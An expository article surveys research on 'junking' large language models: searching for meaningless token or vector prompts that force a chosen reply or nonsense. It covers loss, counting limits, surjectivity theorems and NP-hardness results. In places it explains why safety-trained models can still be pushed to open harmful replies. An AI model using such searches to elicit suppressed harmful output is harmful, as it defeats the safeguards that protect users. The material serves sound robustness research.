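# How hard it is to find inputs that junk a large language model

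## Junk inputs, junk outputs and three senses of "hard"

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that predicts how a given piece of text continues. Chatbots run on such models. People who try to make them misbehave usually start from readable text, such as a disguised version of a forbidden request. Junking happens when either a string that is meaningless to people makes the model give a reply that someone chose in advance, or an input, readable or not, makes the model reply with nonsense.

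The term comes from *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (May 2026), by Rando and Vaiter of Université Côte d'Azur. They studied only the task of forcing a chosen reply. They found it harder than attacks that start from meaningful text, but a very simple search often solved it. Whether that makes junking "hard" depends on what the word means, and defining it requires knowing how a model produces text.

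### From tokens to a reply

Language models operate on tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed list called the vocabulary, written $V$. Most common English words are one token each. Words in other languages break into smaller pieces. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title.

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies discrete input as the basic difference between language models and image models. One can brighten a pixel by one per cent, but no token lies one per cent of the way from "cat" to "dog". A researcher with access to a model's internals can feed it in-between numbers directly (a vector prompt), while someone who can only type is limited to token prompts.

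Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so every token has some probability, though it may be tiny.

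To write a reply, the program picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again on the longer sequence. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a probable next token, and "Darwin" is even more probable after "Charles". The program repeats these steps until it picks a special token that ends the reply.

The rule for picking matters a good deal here. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token:

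$$x_{n+1} = \arg\max_{v \in V} \; p(v \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same input always gives the same output. Chatbots more often draw each token at random according to its probability, because greedy text tends to be bland and repetitive. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable tokens, and at zero it amounts to greedy decoding. Rando and Vaiter used greedy decoding, as did Cherepanova and Zou (2024) in *Talking Nonsense*, an earlier study of gibberish inputs. An input in these studies therefore either always works or never does, whereas under random drawing it might work on one run and fail on the next.

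A conversation with a chatbot is one long token sequence. Software puts the user's words into a chat template, a fixed frame of control tokens that mark where the user's and assistant's turns start. Hugging Face, which distributes open models, warns in its guide *Chat templates* that the wrong control tokens make a model drastically worse, and that without the marker opening the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Many services also place a system prompt, a standing instruction, in front of everything. A user therefore controls only one stretch of what the network processes. Rando and Vaiter worked within that limit by keeping each model's standard template and putting the meaningless string where the user's message goes.

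Safety training comes after the model has learned to predict text. Developers train it further on instructions paired with good responses, some of which are refusals. In one example from Jurafsky and Martin, the instruction is to explain how to obtain someone's social security number, and the response is a refusal. In a later stage, called preference alignment, developers supply two replies to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and one as rejected, and adjust the model to make the chosen reply more probable. This training changes probabilities without deleting any token from the vocabulary or any sentence from the set of texts the model could in principle produce, so it makes sense to look for odd inputs that make a suppressed reply the most probable one again.

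### Loss and perplexity

A search needs a number that tells it whether one input is closer to success than another. Call the text that the search tries to force the target, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_m)$. The loss of an input $x$ is the negative logarithm of the probability of the target given that input:

$$F(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_n, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Each term takes the probability of one target token with the earlier target tokens already in place. The loss is zero when the model produces the target with certainty, and it grows as the target becomes less probable. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token:

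$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(\frac{F(x)}{m}\right)$$

Suppose the target is "All is well", counted as three tokens, and two inputs give it the following invented probabilities.

| | "All" | "is" | "well" | Product | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.15 |
| Input B | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 1.09 |

For input A the three negative logarithms are 0.693, 0.223 and 1.386, which add up to 2.30. A third of that is 0.77, and the exponential of 0.77 is about 2.15. The model's uncertainty at each step is roughly that of a choice between 2.15 equally likely tokens.

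With random sampling at the unaltered probabilities, input A would yield the target one time in ten. The table doesn't show whether greedy decoding would yield it too. "Well" has a probability of only 0.25 at the third step, so greedy decoding picks it if every other token is less likely, but not if another token has a probability of 0.30. Greedy decoding would yield the target from input B, because each probability is above one half and no other token can be more likely. The same is true of any input with a loss below about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, because the product of the probabilities is then above one half, so each probability must be too.

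Loss values from different papers may not be comparable. Rando and Vaiter sum the loss over the target, as above, while Jurafsky and Martin average it. With a sum, a longer target has a higher loss at the same probability per token. Perplexity corrects for length, but it still depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so comparing it between models with different vocabularies is risky.

Perplexity also serves two purposes in this field. Cherepanova and Zou compute it for the target given the input, where a low value means the attack is close to working. Rando and Vaiter compute it for the input itself, where a high value means the string is very improbable under the model. High perplexity would not be a reliable sign of nonsense in replies, because it misses one common kind. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) reports surprisingly low perplexity for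 text that had degenerated into loops, probably because once a phrase has repeated a dozen times, another repetition is the most predictable continuation.

### Forcing a reply and breaking a reply

Rando and Vaiter's junking problem is to find the token prompt $x$ of a given length that minimises $F(x)$, without the help of any meaningful text. Their targets are openings of harmful replies, which a safety-trained model should never produce, but the definition fits any target. Cherepanova and Zou give a harmless example. They used a search program to assemble a string of word fragments, punctuation and bits of markup, and a Llama 2 chat model replied that Hennepin Avenue is a major street in Minneapolis and described its importance for traffic. The reply reads like an encyclopaedia entry. The input is junk, though "meaningless" is a matter of degree, since it contains a few recognisable words.

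Suppose somebody asks a model for the capital of France, and the model repeats the word "the" until the system cuts it off. The input is an ordinary question and the output is junk. Many things could trigger this fault, including glitch tokens, which are rare vocabulary entries that a model cannot process normally.

Researchers define junk outputs differently. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) uses a second language model as a judge, with instructions to flag garbled symbols, loops, word salad such as "Purple Monday calculates the refusal of seventeen", and replies that begin well but trail off into nonsense. Coherent replies do not count as junk, even if they are wrong, vague or refusals. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) uses a narrower rule. Its judge looks for repetition that makes no progress, unless the prompt asks for repetition. A reply that loops for a while but then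 ends by itself counts as healthy under this rule, but as junk under the first.

The judge's "junk" verdicts seem fairly dependable. Human reviewers in that study confirmed 97 to 99 per cent of them on three models. There is less evidence about missed cases. The reviewers checked seven replies that had hit the length limit but that the judge had passed as healthy, and they marked one as degenerate.

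Junk inputs do not in general cause junk outputs. When one of Cherepanova and Zou's strings failed to force its target output, the chat model described the message as cryptic and offered an interpretation. Forcing a fluent, specific reply with a meaningless string is a different failure from setting off a loop with a readable question, so evidence about one is not necessarily evidence about the other.

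### What counts as success

The difficulty of a search also depends on how much of the output it has to control. The strictest goal is one exact string with nothing before or after it, so the target is the string's tokens plus the special token that ends the reply. Cherepanova and Zou are slightly less strict. They record an "exact match" whenever the reply includes the target, so the reply with the extra remark about traffic on Hennepin Avenue still counted.

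Rando and Vaiter require only that the reply begin with a given opening. Any input that forces an exact reply also forces its opening, so forcing an opening is never harder than forcing an exact reply that begins with it. They reason that a model that has produced the first words of an answer will tend to continue it. They also note that a safety-trained model may produce the forced opening and refuse in the next sentence, so a loss of zero guarantees only the opening.

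Someone who wants junk output can accept any member of a huge set. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{47}$ sequences of ten tokens, and nearly all of them are word salad. But training has pushed the model to put most of its probability on the small fraction that are coherent, so the size of the set is a poor guide to how often an input produces junk. The searcher also needs a different score, such as the length of the reply or a judge's verdict, because $F(x)$ has no meaning without a fixed $y$.

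### Three questions behind "hard"

"Junking is hard" can mean that no suitable input exists. In this sense, a target is hard for a given model and input length if no token prompt of that length makes greedy decoding produce it. If the output is instead sampled from the full probability distribution, the question of existence is nearly trivial, because every text has some chance of following every input. Knowing that a suitable prompt exists does not show how to find it.

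A computer scientist may instead mean the amount of computation needed to find an input in the worst case, over all the models and targets in some class. A hardness result has to show that every fast method fails on some instances, usually under a standard assumption about computation. It also has to state whether the searcher may inspect the model's parameters or only submit inputs. Trying every input of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would take about $10^{94}$ attempts, but that doesn't prove the problem is hard, because a much faster method may exist.

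In the practical sense, "hard" refers to how much computation an actual search on an actual model takes. Rando and Vaiter measure this in function evaluations, each of which computes the loss for one candidate input. A successful search shows that an input exists and gives an upper bound on the computation needed to find one. A failed search is harder to interpret, because the input may not exist, the search may have used too few evaluations, or the method may have been too crude.

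Three imaginary models show how much these answers can differ. Each takes inputs of 20 tokens from the vocabulary of 50,000. The target is the single word "Goodbye", and the searcher can only submit inputs and read the loss.

The first model answers "Hello" to everything. No input forces "Goodbye", though the searcher could be certain of that only after trying all $10^{94}$.

The second answers "Goodbye" to one secret sequence and has the same loss on every other input. A solution exists, but each failed attempt rules out only itself, so the searcher has to try half of the possible sequences on average.

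The third also has exactly one secret sequence, but each correct token in its correct place lowers the loss by a fixed amount. The searcher can therefore find the token for one position at a time, trying at most 50,000 candidates for each of the 20 positions, or a million function evaluations in total.

Junk inputs exist for both the second and third models, but finding one takes more than eighty orders of magnitude more searching in the second. A worst-case result for a class that contains both models reflects the second, even if every model in actual use resembles the third. Only experiments can show how much the loss helps guide the search on a trained model.

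## Which outputs any input can produce

Greedy decoding gives every prompt exactly one output, so a model cannot have more outputs than prompts. With a vocabulary $V$ there are $|V|^m$ prompts of $m$ tokens and $|V|^n$ strings of $n$ tokens. If the prompt is shorter than the string, the share of strings that some prompt can force is at most

$$\frac{|V|^m}{|V|^n} = |V|^{m-n}$$

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 19-token prompts can force at most one in 32,000 of the possible 20-token strings, or about 0.003 per cent. Allowing shorter prompts as well barely raises this share, because there are about 32,000 times as many 19-token prompts as shorter ones combined. With 10-token prompts, the share is at most about $10^{-45}$.

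This limit holds for a model of any size, however it was trained. A chat template or system prompt changes which outputs the prompts lead to, but it doesn't give the user more prompts to choose from. When tokens are drawn at random, at most one 20-token string can have a probability above one half for any one prompt, so the same limit applies to strings that some prompt produces more than half the time.

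### What the count leaves open

The limit matters to someone who wants one particular string, but it does not stop prompts from producing junk of some kind. There are about $4 \times 10^{85}$ prompts of 19 tokens, and someone who will accept any junk needs only one that sets off word salad or a loop. The number of prompts doesn't limit the length of an output either. A one-token prompt could in principle make a model repeat "the" a million times, which would still count as one output.

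The limit doesn't rule out most readable targets either, because they are such a small share of all strings. Suppose about 20 different tokens would make sense at each position of a 20-token sentence. That gives $20^{20}$, or about $10^{26}$, readable sentences. There are about $10^{27}$ six-token prompts, which is enough for each sentence to have its own, but this doesn't show that every sentence has a six-token prompt that forces it.

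When prompts are as long as the target, the limit rises to 100 per cent, but a model reaches it only if every prompt produces a different output. If a model assigned 20-token outputs to 20-token prompts at random, about 63 per cent of the possible outputs would appear at least once. With 21-token prompts, there would be 32,000 prompts for every possible output, and almost all of the outputs would appear. But trained models tend to produce coherent text, so random strings are probably much harder to reach than these figures suggest.

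One way to force a given output is to ask the model to repeat it. If the model can copy any 20-token string, then prompts a few tokens longer than 20 can force every such string. This is close to the minimum length, since there must be at least as many prompts as outputs. But such a prompt contains the target, and prompts for the junking problem can't contain meaningful text. Requiring a meaningless prompt barely reduces the number of available prompts, because almost all token sequences are meaningless. There are therefore enough junk prompts for targets up to the same length, but whether any of them produces a given target depends on the network.

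### A theorem about freely chosen vectors

Counting prompts doesn't help when they are vectors whose entries can be any real numbers, because there are infinitely many of them. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) asked whether a trained network is surjective, meaning that every output has at least one vector input that produces it.

Most large language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block turns a sequence of vectors into another sequence of the same length. It has an attention layer, which mixes information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, a small network that processes each position separately. The last block's output vector at a given position determines the scores for the next token.

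Modern transformers normalise a vector before either layer processes it, and then add the original vector back to the result. This arrangement is pre-layer normalisation. For a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates whose mean is $\bar{x}$, the normalisation is

$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert / \sqrt{d}} + \beta$$

It subtracts the mean, rescales the vector to length $\sqrt{d}$, multiplies each coordinate by a trained number in $\gamma$ and adds a trained shift $\beta$. However long $x$ is, $\text{LN}(x)$ stays within a fixed distance of zero. If $f$ stands for the attention layer or the perceptron, the whole step is

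$$g(x) = x + f(\text{LN}(x))$$

Since $f$ is continuous and its inputs all lie in a bounded region, its outputs are bounded by some number $M$. The step therefore moves a vector by at most $M$, however far the vector was from zero.

A one-dimensional example shows why $g$ must then be surjective. Let $g(x) = x + h(x)$, where $h$ is continuous and always lies between −5 and 5. Then $g(90)$ is at most 95 and $g(110)$ is at least 105. The graph of $g$ has no jumps, so it crosses 100 somewhere between $x = 90$ and $x = 110$. The same reasoning works for any other output.

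In more dimensions Jiang and Haghtalab use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem: a continuous function that maps a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was. Fix a desired output $y$ and define $F(x) = y - f(\text{LN}(x))$. The length of $F(x)$ is never more than $\lVert y \rVert + M$, so $F$ maps a ball of radius $\lVert y \rVert + M + 1$ into itself. By Brouwer's theorem some $x^*$ satisfies $x^* = y - f(\text{LN}(x^*))$. Moving the last term to the other side gives $g(x^*) = y$, so $x^*$ is the input that the proof needs. (The formula for LN breaks down when all coordinates of $x$ are equal. Real implementations avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator.)

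The argument extends to whole sequences of vectors. It also extends to stacks of blocks, because a composition of surjective functions is surjective. Jiang and Haghtalab state their result for transformers as "almost always surjective", meaning surjective for all parameter values outside a set of zero volume. They need that exception for some other designs, where a weight matrix can collapse the space into fewer dimensions. For pre-layer normalisation the proof works for any continuous $f$, so it covers every parameter setting, including those of an untrained network.

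Safety training cannot remove surjectivity, because the proof depends on adding the input back to a bounded correction, not on anything the model has learned. Surjectivity is also fairly easy to satisfy, since, as Jiang and Haghtalab point out, even the function that returns its input unchanged is surjective.

Without the added input, the guarantee no longer holds. Softmax attention, the standard kind, computes a weighted average of the vectors at the current and earlier positions. Jiang and Haghtalab describe a set of parameters with positive volume for which the weight on the second vector shrinks faster than that vector can grow. If the first output is small, the second cannot be very large, whatever the inputs. Some two-layer perceptrons also lack the guarantee, because when every weight feeding one output coordinate is positive, that coordinate cannot fall below a fixed value.

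### From vectors back to text

Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem about vectors also has a consequence for single tokens. If the last block yields a vector $b$, the probability of token $i$ is proportional to $\exp(b \cdot h_i)$, where $h_i$ is that token's output embedding. Surjectivity allows $b$ to equal $\lambda h_i$ for a large number $\lambda$. If $h_i \cdot h_i$ exceeds $h_i \cdot h_j$ by at least 0.1 for every other token $j$, then with $\lambda = 100$ the score of token $i$ is at least 10 higher than any other score, which makes it at least 22,000 times as probable as any other single token. A larger $\lambda$ brings its probability as close to one as desired. This is stronger than the softmax guarantee that every token has some probability, because greedy decoding now picks token $i$.

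They tested the idea on 45 texts with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Twenty were sentences of 7 to 37 words from 2025 *New York Times* articles, published too late to be in the model's training data, and 25 were strings of 2 to 50 random words. Their program went through the positions in turn, using gradient descent to adjust each input vector until the last block returned the vector for the wanted token. It succeeded on all 45 texts, taking 200 steps and about ten seconds per token.

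The program that produced these sentences could freely adjust one input vector for every output token, and it took the whole text from a single pass through the network, whereas in ordinary generation the user controls only the prompt.

Jiang and Haghtalab also prove that surjectivity fails after two steps of a simplified form of generation. The first output vector, $b_1$, becomes the input at the next position, where the network outputs $b_2$. Each block adds a bounded correction to the vector at each position, so $b_2$ is always within some fixed distance $C$ of $b_1$. Therefore, no prompt can produce a $b_1$ of zero followed by a $b_2$ further than $C$ from zero.

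Real generation feeds back the embedding of the chosen token instead of the raw vector, so the theorem does not cover it exactly. The bound behind the theorem still applies, so the output vector at every position lies within $C$ of the input vector. When somebody types a prompt, every input vector comes from the model's fixed table of embeddings, so the output vectors stay in a bounded region and $\lambda$ cannot be made arbitrarily large.

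The paper's abstract refers to "unavoidable vulnerability to a broad class of adversarial attacks". For language models, that class consists of attacks by people who can write vectors directly into the network. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their theorems do not directly apply to attacks through typed prompts. They also note that the attacker must already know the desired output, so surjectivity alone would not let anyone extract a secret. The result applies more strongly to systems with continuous inputs, such as image generators that start from random noise.

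### How much text one vector can force

A short vector prompt may still force a long text when the model generates over many steps. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how long the text can be. They froze a model's parameters and trained one vector per target text, placing it before the text and adjusting it to minimise the loss. They used passages from old books, fan fiction published after October 2024, and random words from a list of 100,000.

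| Model | Longest book text, in tokens | Longest random text, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 |

For the largest model, a single vector held 1,568 tokens of a book, or several pages. Model size isn't the only factor, since one vector held just 128 tokens for Pythia-2.8B. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, with sixteen holding 7,168 tokens for Llama-3.2-1B, or 448 per vector.

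These lengths slightly overstate how much text a vector can force. Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as reconstructed if the model predicted more than 99 per cent of its tokens when given the correct earlier tokens, so a reconstructed text of 1,568 tokens can contain 15 errors. In free generation, the first error would become part of the input for every later token, and the rest of the text might go wrong. If there were no errors, greedy decoding would reproduce the text exactly.

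For Llama-3.1-8B, the maximum length was the same for fan fiction as for books, so the model was probably not reciting books from its training data. The vector could hold only about half as many tokens of random text. Kuratov and colleagues explain this difference by how much uncertainty the vector has to remove. A language model can guess much of an ordinary sentence from the words before it, so the vector needs to supply only the rest. They measured the uncertainty removed as the drop in total loss when the vector was present. For Llama-3.1-8B, the drop for random words was within 7 per cent of the drop for book text, even though the random texts were about half as long.

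The number of arbitrary tokens one vector can specify is limited, for much the same reason as with token prompts. A vector for Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 coordinates, which hold 32,768 bits when stored as 16-bit numbers. Choosing one token from this model's vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 17 bits, so one vector can specify at most about 1,931 arbitrary tokens. The 316 random tokens in the experiment are about a sixth of that.

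### Counting at finite precision

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of estimate into a theorem in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (ICML). They call an output accessible if some prompt makes the model generate it under greedy decoding. Their theorem covers vector prompts and assumes that every coordinate of the vectors stays between $-r$ and $r$, and that the model cannot distinguish two inputs in the same small cube of side $\varepsilon$.

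Each coordinate then has about $2r/\varepsilon$ values that the model can tell apart. A prompt of $m$ vectors with $d$ coordinates each has $dm$ coordinates, so the number of different outputs is at most

$$\left(1 + \frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

There are $|V|^n$ possible outputs of $n$ tokens. Some of them must be out of reach once $|V|^n$ is the larger number, which happens when

$$n > \left(d\,\frac{\ln(1 + 2r/\varepsilon)}{\ln |V|}\right) m$$

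For Llama-3.2-1B, Meyer and colleagues estimate $r$ at 41.06 and take $\varepsilon$ to be $2^{-10}$, the gap between 1 and the next larger 16-bit number. With 2,048 coordinates and a vocabulary of 128,256, the threshold is about 1,970 tokens for one vector and twice that for two. Past the threshold, each additional token divides the maximum share of strings that can be accessible by 128,256, which is the exponential decay in their result. Two tokens past it, at most about one string in 16 billion is accessible.

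This estimate is close to the 1,931 tokens from counting bits, but slightly looser. A uniform grid of width $2^{-10}$ gives each coordinate about 84,000 values, but a 16-bit number has only 65,536. Real 16-bit numbers are more widely spaced far from zero. When the researchers allowed for this uneven spacing, their estimates changed slightly or moderately, depending on the model.

To test the theorem, Meyer and colleagues repeated the cramming procedure with a stricter criterion. After training the vectors, they let the model generate freely and counted a success only if every token was right. They used one to five vectors, with 20 target texts for each combination of text length and number of vectors. The success rate stayed high up to a certain text length, then dropped steeply, for both book passages and random tokens. The length at which half the attempts succeeded grew almost exactly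 in proportion to the number of vectors. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a straight line accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in this length. For Gemma-3 and Llama-3.2, the drop was less regular, but the growth was still close to linear.

According to the paper's abstract, the theoretical bound is tight to within a factor of less than 10, but the paper's results are a little less favourable. Across seven models, the plain formula predicted 7.8 to 20.4 times the measured number of tokens per vector, and only the three Pythia models were below 10. The best refinement lowered the range to 4.6 to 10.8, with five of the seven models below 10.

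That refinement accounts for the fact that the vectors inside a model fill only part of the space up to radius $r$, and that tokens have unequal shares of it. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, one token is the most probable across 81 per cent of the estimated region, while in most models the typical token has a tiny share. A random string consists mostly of tokens with tiny shares, so it is harder to reach than the plain formula implies.

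Even so, the theorem does not fully explain the drop in the experiments. For Llama-3.2-1B, the measured growth is about 138 tokens per vector, and the plain formula predicts 14.3 times as much. At the measured length there are far more distinguishable inputs than output strings, so counting them doesn't rule out any output, and the drop must have some other cause. The network may ignore most of the differences between inputs that its numbers could represent, or the training procedure may fail to find vectors that exist. Kuratov and colleagues got 512 tokens of book text into one vector for the same model. Their more lenient criterion probably accounts for some of the gap, but their result is still a reason not to treat a failed search as proof that a text is inaccessible.

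### Prompts of unlimited length

In a second theorem, Meyer and colleagues show that a transformer has only finitely many accessible outputs even when the prompt can be any length. They assume that the model cannot distinguish two prompts whose vectors have nearly the same overall distribution, so changing one token in a very long prompt would hardly matter. They call this assumption non-trivial, and it is easy to doubt because a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a long document. Their weaker alternative is that deleting or duplicating a small enough fraction of the tokens makes no difference, but the same doubt applies, since a single "not" is a small fraction of a long document.

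The limit is far too large to matter in practice. For Llama-3.2-1B, the length beyond which the theorem makes most strings inaccessible has more than 10,000 digits. Any model with a maximum input length has finitely many token prompts even without the extra assumption.

To test the theorem, they trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens and then gave them longer ones. Accuracy stayed near 100 per cent up to some length and then fell abruptly. This is weak evidence for the theorem, because only the request to copy was shown to fail, and another prompt might have produced the same string. The failures also came at lengths far shorter than the theoretical limit. They do mean that the copying trick described earlier gives a prompt for every string only up to the length that a model copies reliably.

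### Why the two theorems are compatible

Jiang and Haghtalab prove that every output has an input that produces it, where an output is a sequence of vectors from one pass through the network, with one input vector for each output vector. Meyer and colleagues instead define an output as a string of tokens generated over many steps, which can be much longer than the prompt, and they prove that most long outputs have no such input.

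Surjectivity also requires real numbers of any size and unlimited precision, which no computer has. A network on actual hardware has finitely many possible inputs, so it can return only finitely many vectors and is not strictly surjective. The GPT-2 experiment still worked because it needed only approximate vectors. The model outputs a token whenever the final vector falls in the region where that token has the highest score.

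The finite-precision count doesn't conflict with that experiment either. The experiment used one vector per token, while the formula of Meyer and colleagues allows at least 500 tokens per vector for each of the seven models they studied. Jiang and Haghtalab's result on two-step generation agrees with the accessibility bound, since the guarantee no longer holds once the network has to work from its own output.

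Neither theorem settles much about token prompts. The bound of Meyer and colleagues applies to them, since every token prompt is also a vector prompt, but the simple count at the start of this section is far stricter. It allows one arbitrary output token per prompt token, while their formula allows about 1,970 for Llama-3.2-1B. Surjectivity guarantees that a suitable vector exists somewhere in a continuous space, but the embeddings of Llama-3.2-1B are 128,256 isolated points in a space of 2,048 dimensions, and the proof doesn't show that the vector is one of them.

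The same gap limits what the cramming experiments show about junking. A single vector that means nothing to a person can make a model reproduce pages of text, but someone who types only one token can get at most 128,256 different outputs, one for each entry in the vocabulary.

### How often short token prompts force a chosen token

Experiments with actual token prompts can fill in some of what the theorems leave out. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) used an approach from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system into a desired state. They placed a short prompt in front of each of a set of Wikipedia passages to try to make a chosen token the model's most probable next token after the passage.

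They call a token reachable from a passage if some prompt of at most $k$ tokens makes the model output it. A model is $k$-$\varepsilon$ controllable on a collection of passages and targets if the share of unreachable targets is at most $\varepsilon$. They searched for prompts with programs that repeatedly swap tokens and keep the best result. A failed search doesn't prove that a target is unreachable, so their percentages are lower bounds on the share of reachable targets.

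In tests on Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b, prompts of up to 10 tokens could make the model output the token that really came next in the Wikipedia text at least 97 per cent of the time. This is the easiest kind of target, because a trained model often already ranks the real next token first or close to first. A better test used the 75 tokens that the model ranked as most likely to follow the passage. Prompts of up to 10 tokens could force these at least 85 per cent of the time.

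Some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary were also reachable, sometimes with four prompt tokens or fewer. A very low initial probability therefore doesn't guarantee that a token is out of reach. Safety training that makes a reply improbable may not make it impossible to elicit.

With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about $10^{45}$ prompts of 10 tokens and only 32,000 possible next tokens, so there are more than enough prompts to reach every next token. The experiment shows that prompts to real models often do reach the available targets, at least when the target is one token. Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on how far a given number of control tokens can move the output of a single attention layer. That limit depends on the layer's weight matrices and does not by itself imply a limit for a complete model.

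The experiment differs from the junking problem in two important ways. The Wikipedia passage stayed in the input, so the prompt only had to change a prediction that meaningful text had already shaped. The target was also a single token. Forcing an opening of several tokens is harder because the same prompt has to make each token the most probable one at its position.

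## The worst case: how much computation finding an input can require

Surjectivity and the counting arguments concern whether a suitable input exists. Complexity theory deals with how much computation it takes to decide this for any given network. Given a network, a property of its output and an input length $n$, the problem is to decide whether some input of length $n$ gives the output that property. The property might be that the reply opens with a chosen target, or that it is junk.

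A fast method for this yes-or-no decision problem would usually lead to a fast way of finding the input too. If the method also works when the first few tokens are fixed, the searcher can build the prompt one token at a time, keeping each token for which the answer is still yes.

### A logic puzzle inside a network

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give polynomial-time methods for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has such a method (the conjecture P ≠ NP). NP-complete problems are both NP-hard and in NP.

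A standard NP-complete problem is 3-SAT. It starts from a logical formula made of clauses, and each clause joins three terms with "or". A term is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. A formula with two clauses might be

$$(A \lor B \lor \lnot C) \land (\lnot A \lor \lnot B \lor C)$$

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed how to turn any such formula into a neural network. Their networks consist of ReLU units, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and replace a negative result with zero. Write true as 1 and false as 0. The negation of $x$ is then $1 - x$, and a clause with terms $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ becomes

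$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3))$$

If all three terms are 0, $y$ is 0. If one or more is 1, the maximum is 0 and $y$ is exactly 1. The last unit adds the clause values, so its output equals the number of clauses only when every clause is true.

For the formula above, setting $A$ and $B$ to 1 and $C$ to 0 gives 1 for the first clause and 0 for the second, a total of 1. Changing $B$ to 0 makes both clauses true and brings the total to 2.

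Now suppose the network outputs junk when the total equals the number of clauses, and "Hello" otherwise. The inputs that cause junk are then exactly the solutions of the formula. With three variables there are eight inputs to try, but with 300 there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$. The network itself stays small, since it needs only one ReLU unit and a few connections per clause. A method that quickly found junk inputs for every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. This is true even if the method can inspect the weights, because they contain the same information as the formula.

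Katz and colleagues also wanted the result to hold for inputs that can be any number between 0 and 1, so they needed an extra test that only values near 0 or 1 pass. The test in their appendix requires $\max(0, \epsilon - x) + \max(0, x - 1 + \epsilon)$ to lie between 0 and $\epsilon$, for a small $\epsilon$. As printed, the test doesn't work, because the expression is zero at $x = 0.5$, so 0.5 passes. Requiring $\max(0, x) - 2\max(0, x - 0.5)$ to be zero instead would fix it, since within this range that expression is zero only at 0 and 1. Token prompts don't need the test, because tokens are discrete.

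Their main aim was to solve such problems in practice. They applied their program, also called Reluplex, to 45 networks from a prototype system for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network had 300 ReLU units. A unit either passes its sum on or outputs zero, so a naive method might have to consider $2^{300}$ combinations. Reluplex still proved several properties, including that a network never reports the way as clear when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. Many of the units turned out not to affect the answer. NP-completeness did not make these networks intractable, though they were tiny compared with a language model.

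### What the theorems about transformers assume

A transformer is more complicated than a stack of ReLU units, and its inputs vary in length. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies transformers that read a whole sequence and return a single number, accepting the sequence if the number is 1. The problem is to decide whether a given transformer accepts at least one sequence. Its difficulty depends heavily on the numerical precision and the permitted sequence length.

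| Precision | Input length | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Grows with the logarithm of the input length | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Any | At most $n$, with $n$ written as $n$ strokes | NP-complete |
| Any | At most $n$, with $n$ written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Fixed number of bits, repeating position signals | Unlimited | In NEXPTIME |
| Fixed number of bits, arbitrary position signals | Unlimited | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |

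"Undecidable" means that no program can give the right answer for every network, however long it runs. Sälzer and colleagues proved undecidability with a tiling puzzle. The tiles form a triangle with one tile in the top row, two in the next and so on, and rules specify which tiles may be neighbours. The puzzle is to determine whether a correct triangle of any size starts and ends with two given tiles, and no program can solve every such puzzle.

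Their network receives a triangle as a sequence of tiles, row by row. Its first two layers compute the row and column of every tile. The third layer compares each tile with its neighbour in the same row and with the tile below it, and the fourth combines the results. The network accepts a sequence only if the whole triangle is correct, so deciding whether it accepts any sequence means solving the puzzle.

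A limit on length makes the problem decidable, since a program can try every sequence up to that length. The NP-complete case is the relevant one for junking because the searcher has to write out the prompt and run the model on it, so a limit of 1,000 tokens should count as 1,000 units of problem size. The same limit takes only ten digits in binary, and ten more digits would allow prompts about a thousand times as long. Checking a solution can then take exponentially many steps in the size of the problem, and NEXPTIME is the counterpart of NP for such problems.

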